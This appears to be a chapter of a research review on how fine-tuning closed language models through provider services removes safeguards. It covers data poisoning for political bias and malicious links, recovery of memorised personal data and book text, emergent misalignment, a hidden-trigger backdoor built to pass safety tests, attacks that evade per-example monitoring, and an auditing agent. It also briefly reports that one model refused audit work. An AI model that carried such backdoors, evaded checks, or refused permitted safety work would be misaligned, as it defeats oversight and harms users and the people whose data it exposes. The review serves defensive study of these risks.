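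Claude 3 Haiku was the strongest Claude model that outsiders could fine-tune in 2025, so Murphy and colleagues could not test any version of Sonnet or Opus. Later work on Haiku 4.5 involved Anthropic staff, and Zhu and colleagues attacked Opus 4.6 only with prompts. The tests on Google's models went as far as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat most of the experiments on OpenAI models. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with every model that customers have fine-tuned from them.

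## Harms beyond answering forbidden questions

In most experiments so far, the person who fine-tunes the model also asks the harmful questions. Pelrine and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also make a model harm other people. A customer can put an altered model into an app whose users know nothing about the training. The model can also harm people who never use it, by revealing their personal details or copying their books. Some of these harms can happen by accident, when nobody has checked the training file closely.

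### Users who trust the model

Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 to be hostile to Hillary Clinton. They added 15, 30 or 60 biased question-and-answer pairs about her to 2,269 ordinary examples from an online tutorial. They asked each model 20 questions about Clinton and had a newer, untuned version of GPT-4 rate the answers.

| Biased examples | Share of the file | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
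|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned GPT-4) | – | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 5% | 0% | 95% |

With 20 questions, the difference between 95 and 100 per cent is a single answer. The rise from 5 to 30 per cent is five answers, and a gap that large would appear about 9 per cent of the time even if the training had no effect. The jump to 100 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Pelrine and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one version of the experiment with Donald Trump as the subject, and they found no loss in the model's general performance.

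The change would be hardest to notice in the model trained on 15 biased examples. It gave 12 positive answers, compared with 13 from the untuned model, and most of the new hostile answers replaced neutral ones. A developer who tried a few questions could easily miss the difference.

The same thing could happen by accident. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' past conversations might unknowingly include 15 hostile ones in every 2,300. An outsider could also plant them on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The experiment probably overstates the accidental risk. Pelrine and colleagues had a language model write the biased answers, with instructions to endorse conspiracy theories, so the examples all had the same bias. Real conversations would be more mixed, and friendly remarks about a politician might offset some of the hostile ones.

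In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4 on conspiracy theories. The share of truthful answers to open-ended questions fell from 100 to 6.6 per cent, both for theories in the training file and for new ones. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 new theories, with one truthful answer. The effect also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers phrased the open-ended question differently, 60 per cent of the answers about new theories were truthful. When they asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model judged every new theory correctly. It therefore still had the right information, but rarely gave it in reply to one style of question.

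In the smallest of these tests, Pelrine and colleagues used 35 examples to train GPT-4 to put an address of their choosing into the web links in its code. The model did so in three of four manual trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The questions called for a link, so the trials don't show how often the fault would appear in everyday programming. Still, a single altered link could make a programmer download a virus or send data to a stranger, and someone copying suggested code could easily overlook it.

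A dishonest developer can do all of this without fine-tuning. The developer can rewrite links in the model's output with a few lines of code, and Pelrine and colleagues produced an assistant biased against Clinton by writing the bias into its system prompt. Fine-tuning adds more danger when the developer is honest, because a colleague can spot a bias by reading the system prompt, but a bias that enters through one training example in 150 leaves nothing obvious to find.

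### People whose details the model reveals

Pelrine and colleagues also trained GPT-4 on the e-mail addresses of 10 people, mostly AI researchers, and asked the model for the addresses of 20 other researchers. They confirmed that 10 of its answers were correct, but eight of these were simple combinations of a name and a domain, which anyone could guess. Only the other two are good evidence that the model revealed memorised addresses.

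In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used a public collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron, which earlier research had suggested was part of the model's training data. After fine-tuning on 10 pairs of names and e-mail addresses, the model gave the right address for 69.9 per cent of the other people they asked about. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, the figure was 65.8 per cent.

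Prompt jailbreaks overcame the untuned model's refusals but produced no correct addresses. The version without examples drew an e-mail address in reply to 83.4 per cent of the requests, and adding five real examples to the prompt didn't improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues had tried eight kinds of jailbreak, most of which OpenAI had already blocked, so a better prompt might have done more. But refusals were clearly not the only obstacle, and fine-tuning supplied something that these prompts did not.

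Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning restored the model's memory of addresses that it had learned early in its training and partly forgotten as it went on to other material. To study this, they trained small open-weight GPT-2 models on personal data and then on unrelated tasks. The models' internal representations of names and addresses survived in most layers and changed mainly in the last one. Fine-tuning on a few real name and address pairs brought the last layer closer to its earlier state. Pairs that the model had never seen, or that the researchers had made up, did not have this effect.

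However, guessing could account for much of the result. Company email addresses usually follow a standard format, and 10 examples may be enough for a model to learn Enron's format. In the GPT-2 experiments, the largest model recovered 35.19 per cent of all addresses but only 3.71 per cent of those outside Enron's own domain. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo don't include this breakdown.

Results from Llama 2 provide some evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was not just guessing the addresses. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version on 100 pairs, and it got no Enron addresses right. Meta had tried to keep sources with a lot of personal information out of Llama 2's training data, so it had probably never seen the e-mails. If knowing the format were enough, Llama 2 should have guessed a few addresses correctly. But it is a weaker model than GPT-3.5 Turbo and may have been worse at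 guessing.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models where people lived, using names and places from WikiText, another public dataset. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the prompt jailbreaks, a gap that an address format can't explain.

Both datasets were public, so the experiments exposed nothing secret. They also don't show how often a model would reveal a private person's details if that person appeared only once or twice in its training data. OpenAI acknowledged the findings. Its filter later blocked two of Chen's training files when Pelrine and colleagues submitted them to fine-tune GPT-4.

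### Authors and publishers

Models memorise published writing as well as personal details. Chatbots rarely recite this writing in ordinary use, partly because their later training teaches them to behave like assistants. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo this training, one of which uses fine-tuning, and recovered thousands of training examples. Cooper, one of Nasr's co-authors, writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the team fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles. They counted a passage only if it matched the original for at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a coincidence.

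Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried the same with books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' services, along with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a company selling writing software might choose. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, taking 100 answers for each summary and always leaving the test book out of the training file. In one set of experiments, the training file held other books by the test book's author. In another, it held only novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other writers.

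Untuned GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest passage any of the models produced in a single answer was more than 460 words. A customer can cause this without uploading copyrighted text. In a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on books like those in the original training data restores the model's access to text it had stored. Experiments on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model support this. The version without assistant training reproduced books at length, the assistant version mostly did not, and fine-tuning restored much of the copying.

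Liu and colleagues' best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, is more doubtful. They measured book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matched in any of the answers. The average was 7.4 per cent for untuned GPT-4o and 48.5 per cent for the three models trained on Murakami.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much memorised text. But five words in a row can match by chance, especially when the researchers pool 100 answers for each passage. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues deleted matches that repeated five or more words of the summary, but a model could still arrange scattered words from the summary in the order they appear in the book.

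The current version of the paper breaks the matches down by length, as Cooper had wanted:

| Length of the match | Trained on the same author | Trained on Murakami, tested on others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| **Average coverage of a book** | **35.2%** | **48.5%** |

Most of the coverage comes from very short matches. The 37-word standard falls in the band from 20 to 49 words, so matches that meet it make up between 5.6 and 11.7 per cent of the coverage in the Murakami experiment, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent of an average book. When the training file came from the same author, the equivalent figure was about 1 per cent.

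A few very popular books are exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, counting only matches of more than 50 words. The models tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing books with the answers their models had written for unrelated books. The average was 11.1 per cent, well below 48.5 per cent, but this leaves out any help the model gets from a summary of the right book. Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books that came out after the model's training. The experiment with machine-written stories suggests that the true figure is higher than 11 per cent, because it raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, while the longest match stayed at 18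 words.

Liu and colleagues address the worry about summaries by showing that summaries containing more of the book's wording did not lead to noticeably longer matches. This supports the findings about long passages, but it is weaker evidence about short matches because the analysis used only the longest match for each passage.

People also probably wouldn't use this method instead of buying a book. The user needs a copy to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or some $140 per book. Authors have more reason to worry about unintentional copying. Liu and colleagues warn that people who train a model to imitate a writer's style may publish that writer's sentences without recognising them.

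The findings may also matter in court. Liu and colleagues note that two American rulings in favour of AI companies relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books in their training data. Cooper wrote the critique because plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about using the study. A handful of passages hundreds of words long are better evidence that a model contains copies than a high coverage figure is.

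Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have replied to the study in public. In 2023, both companies told the US Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of the training data. Google's service blocked some of the copying, often by returning an empty answer with a notice that named the book, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. The filter works outside the weights, so fine-tuning did not remove it. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of the books for comparison, although a filter could also work from compact fingerprints of the text.

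### Broad changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training file doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is now usually called emergent misalignment, after the paper's title.

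OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and looked for its cause. The researchers asked each model 44 questions about topics such as health, money, power and its opinion of humans. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o graded the answers with a stricter rubric than Betley and colleagues used. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones and read a sample of the highest-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

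They also trained models on bad advice in eight other fields, including medicine, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Control models trained on good advice or secure code did not become misaligned, so the wrong answers caused the misalignment, not the subject matter or fine-tuning itself. Every kind of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors, which a customer checking a training file is more likely to miss, led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

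Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, when the researchers used a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Customers could never fine-tune o3-mini, but they could fine-tune its successor, o4-mini, and a badly designed grader could in principle have caused the same problem there.

The leading explanation is that the model takes on a character. In its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including criminals and villains, from text by and about them. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may teach it that the speaker is a bad person, so it answers other questions as such a person would. This would explain why the effect spreads to topics far from programming or cars.

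To test the idea, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. They picked the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time and found 10 that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential one responded to what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the component and observed the result. The reasoning models provided some further support, since after training with a grader that rewarded bad advice, they sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as another character, such as a "bad boy".

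Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single component in a well-behaved model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful components and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models malicious, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did.

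Wang and colleagues also saw less broad misalignment with data written by people. It appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. So a company that trains a model on its own documents probably runs a smaller risk than the experiments with bad advice might suggest. The risk is higher for a company that uses another language model to generate thousands of training answers without checking them.

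The damage is also easy to repair once someone notices it, at least in this case. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

### Why tests of refusals miss these harms

A model fine-tuned to be biased against Clinton could still pass a safety test by refusing every forbidden request, because questions about a politician are allowed. The same test could miss a model that puts harmful links in computer code, because requests for code are also allowed. A test that includes requests for private e-mail addresses could detect a model fine-tuned to reveal them, because GPT-4 normally refuses such requests.

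Another reason copied text is hard to detect is that expanding a summary into a page of fiction is a permitted task, and the page may contain nothing offensive. Only a comparison with the original book would show that the model had copied it.

Refusals are also a poor guide to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on an internal version of GPT-4o without refusal training. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment score was 7 per cent, which came from a few narrow areas such as suicide, and it was not malicious in general. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. A model can therefore lack refusals without being malicious. If a malicious model can also still refuse forbidden requests, it would pass a test that measures only refusals.

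A provider could instead ask the model ordinary questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. That should reveal a broad change like the one in GPT-4o, but narrow changes are harder to find. The model trained on data that included 15 biased examples gave five more hostile answers to 20 questions about one person, so a tester who didn't know whom to ask about would probably see nothing wrong. The tester might find a clue in the training file, but would have to spot the 15 examples among more than 2,000.

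Wang and colleagues also suggest looking inside the model. The most relevant components distinguished the misaligned models they studied from the others on the basis of a single question. The toxic-persona component sometimes indicated misalignment before it appeared in the models' answers. This check detects a change of character, so it would probably miss an altered link or a page of *Coraline*.

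## What provider checks catch and what they miss

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a fine-tuned model's answers before the customer can use the model. This test comes after the training-data filter and before monitoring in use, and it would miss several of the harms just described. Microsoft runs its own checks on the OpenAI models it offers, so the two companies protect many of the same models in different ways.

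| Check | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Rejects files with too many examples that violate its usage policies, or that aim at outputs that do | Looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm; the job fails above a set severity |
| Post-training safety test | 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold; one failed category blocks deployment | The same four categories as the filter; too high a rate of harmful answers blocks deployment |
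| Monitoring in use | From GPT-5 onwards, sorts requests by risk; warnings, then loss of access | Content filters and abuse detection |

Neither company's documentation says how many harmful jobs these checks catch. The measurements come from outside researchers, and some are old.

### Filtering the training file

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through three public moderation tools and the GPT-4 judge they used to rate answers.

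| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |
| GPT-4 judge | 100% (request and answer rated together) | 100% (request and answer rated together) |

Perspective and Detoxify measure how toxic the language is, so they can miss a politely worded explanation of a crime. The GPT-4 judge did better because it had a policy to apply and could consider what an answer would help someone do. It flagged all 100 examples, but all of them were harmful, so the test didn't measure how often it would flag harmless ones.

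OpenAI's deployed filter flagged none of the 100 examples, even though OpenAI said it combined the Moderation API with a system built on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set the filter to flag much less than the public tool did. If so, the models of the day could already recognise this material, and OpenAI had chosen to let doubtful files through rather than reject honest customers.

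Those figures are out of date. Pelrine and colleagues found that by December 2023, OpenAI's filter was rejecting openly harmful files for GPT-4 but still accepting them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's current fine-tuning guide describes the test of the finished model but not the filter. The best evidence of how the filter works today is a rejection message that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. The customer said OpenAI rejected the file for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. This is one person's account, but it fits the pattern from 2023.

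The words "too many" imply that the filter tolerates a few bad examples. That is reasonable for a large file of real conversations, where a few are bound to be unpleasant, but riskier if a few are enough to do damage. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, although Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that 10 are too few to influence a model's answers noticeably. Microsoft's claim may still be true of tone or format.

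Microsoft documents its own filter more fully. A customer whose file fails gets a message naming the categories and doesn't pay for the job. Microsoft added the filter and the later test when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning, partly to prevent deliberate misuse, according to its announcement. The four categories only partly serve that aim because they omit fraud and malware. Qi and colleagues tested both and found them among the areas where safeguards weakened most easily.

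In the 2025 tests by Murphy and colleagues, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock filtered the training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not.

A stricter filter would still miss the files described earlier that remove refusals without containing anything objectionable. Even the GPT-4 judge flagged none of the 10 examples in Qi and colleagues' second file. A provider that rejected every such file would also reject a good deal of ordinary business data, so providers also need to check the model after training.

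### Testing the finished model

OpenAI tests for violence, hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm instructions, expressions of self-harm intent, illicit acts, propaganda, advice that violates its policies, and two grades of sensitive data. Each category has its own threshold, so a model that is dangerous in only one of them can't pass by scoring well in the others.

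Outsiders can't tell how strict the test is. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of questions, and it defines several categories only as content that violates OpenAI's policies. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, developers quote error messages that show failures of an evaluation called "refusals_v3" in categories such as hate, illicit and sexual. The name suggests that the test measures whether the model still refuses, so it would miss altered links or a political bias.

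Microsoft's fine-tuning test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics to score simulated conversations. In its general safety evaluations, Microsoft has one version of GPT-4o write adversarial prompts and another label the severity of the answers, from very low to high. Microsoft then calculates a defect rate, the percentage of answers with undesired content. The fine-tuning test probably works similarly, but the page describing it doesn't give this detail.

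Microsoft also lets customers pause a job partway through training and deploy the partly trained model, but only if it passes the safety evaluation. Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning now includes the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5, while its older page on the safety checks names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. However, in an April 2026 note on its OpenAI models, Microsoft still described checks on both training data and outputs, without limiting them to those three models.

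When a model fails, both companies name the categories responsible, and OpenAI suggests adding training data in those areas. Honest customers need this information to fix the training file, but a dishonest customer can also learn from it what the provider noticed.

A test of this kind can find faults that appear in response to ordinary questions. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of such questions, the chance that n independent questions will reveal at least one is

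1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of test questions, a provider that asks 100 questions will see at least one harmful answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Asking more questions makes the provider more certain, as long as the model behaves the same way in the test as it will for the customer.

Testing a fine-tuned model may not reveal that its safeguards have been removed. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a hidden trigger, a signal that changes a model's behaviour and that only the attacker knows. On 330 test instructions, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent without the trigger and 63.3 per cent with it.

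The ordinary test found about 14 harmful answers, against 6 for the original model. A gap that small could easily be chance, and a provider that blocked models over it would block many harmless ones. With the trigger, the model gave about 209 harmful answers. Asking more ordinary questions would not have helped, because the triggered behaviour never appeared in reply to them.

Training the model with a trigger made it less obedient than the same kind of training without one, which had produced a rate of 91.8 per cent, but it allowed the model to pass for a safe one. Good results on a safety test are therefore evidence of how a model responds to the questions in the test, but weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise if its owner had a reason to prepare it for the test.

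### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring has an advantage over both earlier checks because the provider sees the customer's actual requests and the model's actual answers. To use the hidden trigger, the customer has to include it in a request.

OpenAI's system of warnings and suspensions depends partly on information from customers. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a code for the individual end user, to each request, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI also relies on developers to stop a blocked user from opening another account in their app.

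This arrangement suits an honest company with a few bad users, but it is much less effective against a customer who has altered a model for their own use, because that customer decides which identifiers to send. OpenAI then has to act on the whole account, and its published procedure usually allows about seven days between the warning and the loss of access. OpenAI also says it may limit access or block an account for suspicious activity, so it may act faster in a serious case.

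Microsoft supplies its OpenAI models with content filters, which it now calls guardrails, and separate models that detect abuse. In a question on Microsoft's support site, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) mentions that her organisation has approval to change the content filters on the models it deploys. Microsoft also advises customers to monitor and audit their fine-tuned models themselves, but this doesn't stop customers who remove safeguards deliberately.

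Outsiders can't easily measure how well monitoring works. A researcher can see at once whether a filter has rejected a file, but a warning from monitoring may come days later or not at all. If nothing happens, the provider may have missed the requests, or seen them and decided they didn't justify action.

Attackers can also design their attacks to evade monitoring. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) found that a harmful fine-tuning job can get past checks that examine training examples one at a time. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) found more generally that checks can be defeated if they judge each example or query separately.

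### Auditing the file and the model together

Egler and colleagues published an auditing agent in October 2025 to address this problem. It works roughly like a human investigator who finds something strange in a training file, forms a theory about its purpose, and questions the fine-tuned model based on that theory. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions and a set of tools, but no special training.

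The auditing agent can read the training file, question both models, and have copies of another model summarise the whole file in case its own reading misses something. It can run the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study, either unchanged or adapted to patterns it has found in the data. It can also write and run short programs. An audit takes about 20 steps. The provider decides which risk score is high enough to block a job.

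Egler and colleagues tested it on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuning jobs that they had run through OpenAI's service. All eight harmful jobs had passed OpenAI's existing checks, but this doesn't show how often those checks fail in general, because the researchers chose attacks that were known to be hard to detect.

Each job was audited 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the audits detected harmful jobs at three false-alarm rates.

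| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful questions only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Free questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and free questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, free questions and adapted harmful questions | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, free questions, adapted harmful questions and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
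| All of these and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The check in the first row is the closest to a conventional post-training test, and it caught about one in five harmful jobs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The training file alone was slightly more informative. Detection improved much more when the agent could use what it had read in the file to decide how to test the model, which supports examining the file and the model together.

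With all the tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, and it could often explain the attack. In several cases, it correctly described what the data were meant to teach and then confirmed this by questioning the model. It also detected attacks of the kind Halawi and colleagues described, which neither a filter nor a standard safety test would catch.

The headline figure of 56.2 per cent is fragile, however. For each set of tools there were 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means a single false alarm. If the provider allows no false alarms, detection with all the tools falls from about 90 of the 160 audits to 10. The next-to-last row shows the same problem, because adding summaries seems to reduce detection from 47.7 to 4.2 per cent, although the two sets of tools do about equally well at a 5 per cent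 false-alarm rate. A few high scores for harmless jobs can cause swings this large.

One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5 per cent. Even that figure assumes the audits were independent, although they covered only five harmless fine-tuning jobs. A provider's customers upload far more varied data. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits that produced the result, which tends to make a detector look better than it would on new jobs.

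The ranking changes under AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The full set of tools scored 0.811, below both the file alone (0.849) and the combination of the file, free questions and adapted harmful questions (0.865). More tools raised the scores of harmful jobs, but they also raised the scores of some harmless ones.

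#### What the agent got wrong

The agent was worst at detecting a job whose data contained no visible sign of harm. When it did flag that job, it often did so because it misidentified the job as a different kind of attack. The average detection rate over eight attacks overstates the protection against a well-informed attacker, who would choose the attack that the agent detects least often.

The false alarms are harder to interpret. One of the harmless jobs trained a model on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Another job used insecure code written for teaching, which an attacker could conceivably exploit, and a third used the Alpaca dataset. Egler and colleagues counted a high score for any of these jobs as an error.

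Flagging a customer who trains on Alpaca is an error if the provider is looking only for malicious customers, since this one means no harm. But the model may still have lost some of its refusals, as GPT-4.1 did in Xie and colleagues' tests. A provider that cares about the finished model would want a warning, and might offer to help repair the model rather than ban the customer.

The agent can also wrongly blame fine-tuning for a harmful answer, because a determined tester can get one from almost any model. Comparing the answers with those of the original model should help, but Egler and colleagues acknowledge the problem as a limitation of their approach.

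Part of the inconsistency comes from the agent, which can focus too heavily on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore ran 10 audits of each job and gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before deciding. When the agents had only the training file and free questions, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent. This looks like the more dependable of the two results, although a provider would have to pay for 10 audits and a review for every job.

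The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 per cent of harmful jobs and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, was also available, but its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. Newer models might be considerably better auditors if their developers allow them to work with such material.

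#### Using the score

Even at the reported rates, most of the agent's alarms could be false, because harmful jobs are probably rare. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is harmful and a provider receives 100,000 jobs. The agent would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 999 of the others, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. If one job in 100 were harmful, more than one alarm in three would be correct. The true share of harmful jobs isn't public. A provider could sensibly use the score to choose jobs for human review, but closing accounts on the score alone would be hard to justify.

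Egler and colleagues write that attackers could still frequently evade the agent, and they don't claim that it is ready for use. They say it needs to detect more attacks, raise fewer false alarms and cost less. They tried to distract it with material planted in the training file and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They suggest letting future agents hold longer conversations with the model and look at its internal activity.

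There seems to be no direct successor so far. The related *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) also compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but its auditor never sees the training file. The auditor looks for a task on which someone has planted biased content. For each task on a prepared list, it sends both models a fixed set of prompts and examines the probabilities they give to possible next words. The first stage needs only the probabilities of the five most likely words at each position.

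This kind of audit could be useful to a company that buys a fine-tuned model and has no access to the fine-tuning data. It also targets the narrow changes that refusal tests miss, such as hostility to one politician. But the method assumes that the affected task is on the auditor's list. The auditor doesn't need to know which task is affected but must have thought to include it, which may be difficult when the change concerns one person or one kind of web link.

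### Harmless jobs that providers reject

Providers could catch more harmful jobs by making every check stricter, but they would also reject more harmless ones. It is unclear how often harmless jobs are already rejected, because the evidence consists of complaints on support forums. The customers say their data is harmless, but nobody else has checked it, and people whose jobs went through have no reason to post.

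The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the rejected file through OpenAI's current public moderation tool at an extremely strict threshold of 0.001, and it flagged nothing. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports a similar mismatch for GPT-4o data that Microsoft's service had rejected for violence. If these accounts are right, customers can't use the public tool to find out whether a file will pass. The rejections may still have been correct, because in 2023 the public tool missed most of the openly harmful examples.

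Ayala describes a more basic conflict. Her organisation wanted to train a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, and Microsoft's filter flagged 70 items for violence. The filter may well have been right, but she considered the items essential to the classifier, so deleting them was no solution. Her organisation had permission to adjust content filters, but only for deployed models, so this didn't help with training. A fixed threshold treats her the same way as a customer who wants a model to produce violent text.

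Other complaints concern the safety test of the finished model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same file and settings that had passed before, but the new model failed. The file contained data-analysis questions and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests that the fault lay in the test rather than the file.

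Sometimes the safety test doesn't reach a verdict. The log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that training had finished and the new model existed when the test began. The test then failed three times with internal errors, and OpenAI marked the whole job as failed. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reports the same sequence in three runs on two different models. The test found no violation in these cases, but the customers still got no usable model. OpenAI made the right choice for security, because releasing models whenever the test crashed would give attackers a reason to make it crash.

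The effects of a monitoring mistake can last longer than those of a failed fine-tuning job. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual safety identifier, so a person blocked by mistake stays blocked under that identifier. It offers a special access programme for life sciences customers whose legitimate work needs a less restricted service.

A developer who follows the provider's rules can also end up with a model that violates them. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a customer used OpenAI's moderation tool to screen every prompt in the training file, as well as users' requests and the model's answers. The model still occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text. The customer's filter should have kept this text from users, but the customer worried that OpenAI would penalize the account for it.

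## How providers changed access between 2023 and 2026

Providers decide who can submit fine-tuning jobs and for which models, and their checks determine which jobs succeed. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service to more customers and stronger models, although researchers kept reporting that fine-tuning could remove safeguards. In May 2026, it began to close the service, citing falling demand rather than safety in its explanation to developers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft continued to offer fine-tuning of closed models.

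### The first disclosures

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning on 22 August 2023 through a new API. According to OpenAI's list of past retirements, it announced on the same day that the old API would close on 4 January 2024 and that every model trained through it would stop working. OpenAI was therefore still moving existing customers to the new API when the first attacks on the new API appeared.

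Qi and colleagues shared their results on GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI before publishing them in October 2023, and Zhan and colleagues did the same with their GPT-4 results in November. OpenAI then added more filtering of training data, but Zhan and colleagues reported that their file still passed. About a month later, Pelrine and colleagues submitted the same file to fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI rejected it.

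This is the clearest case of a disclosure that changed a provider's checks. The same file, submitted for the same model, got a different result, and OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI also seems to have done more than ban one known file, because it rejected two other openly harmful files that Pelrine and colleagues submitted for GPT-4. The change took more than one attempt, since the first new filters missed the file that Zhan and colleagues had reported.

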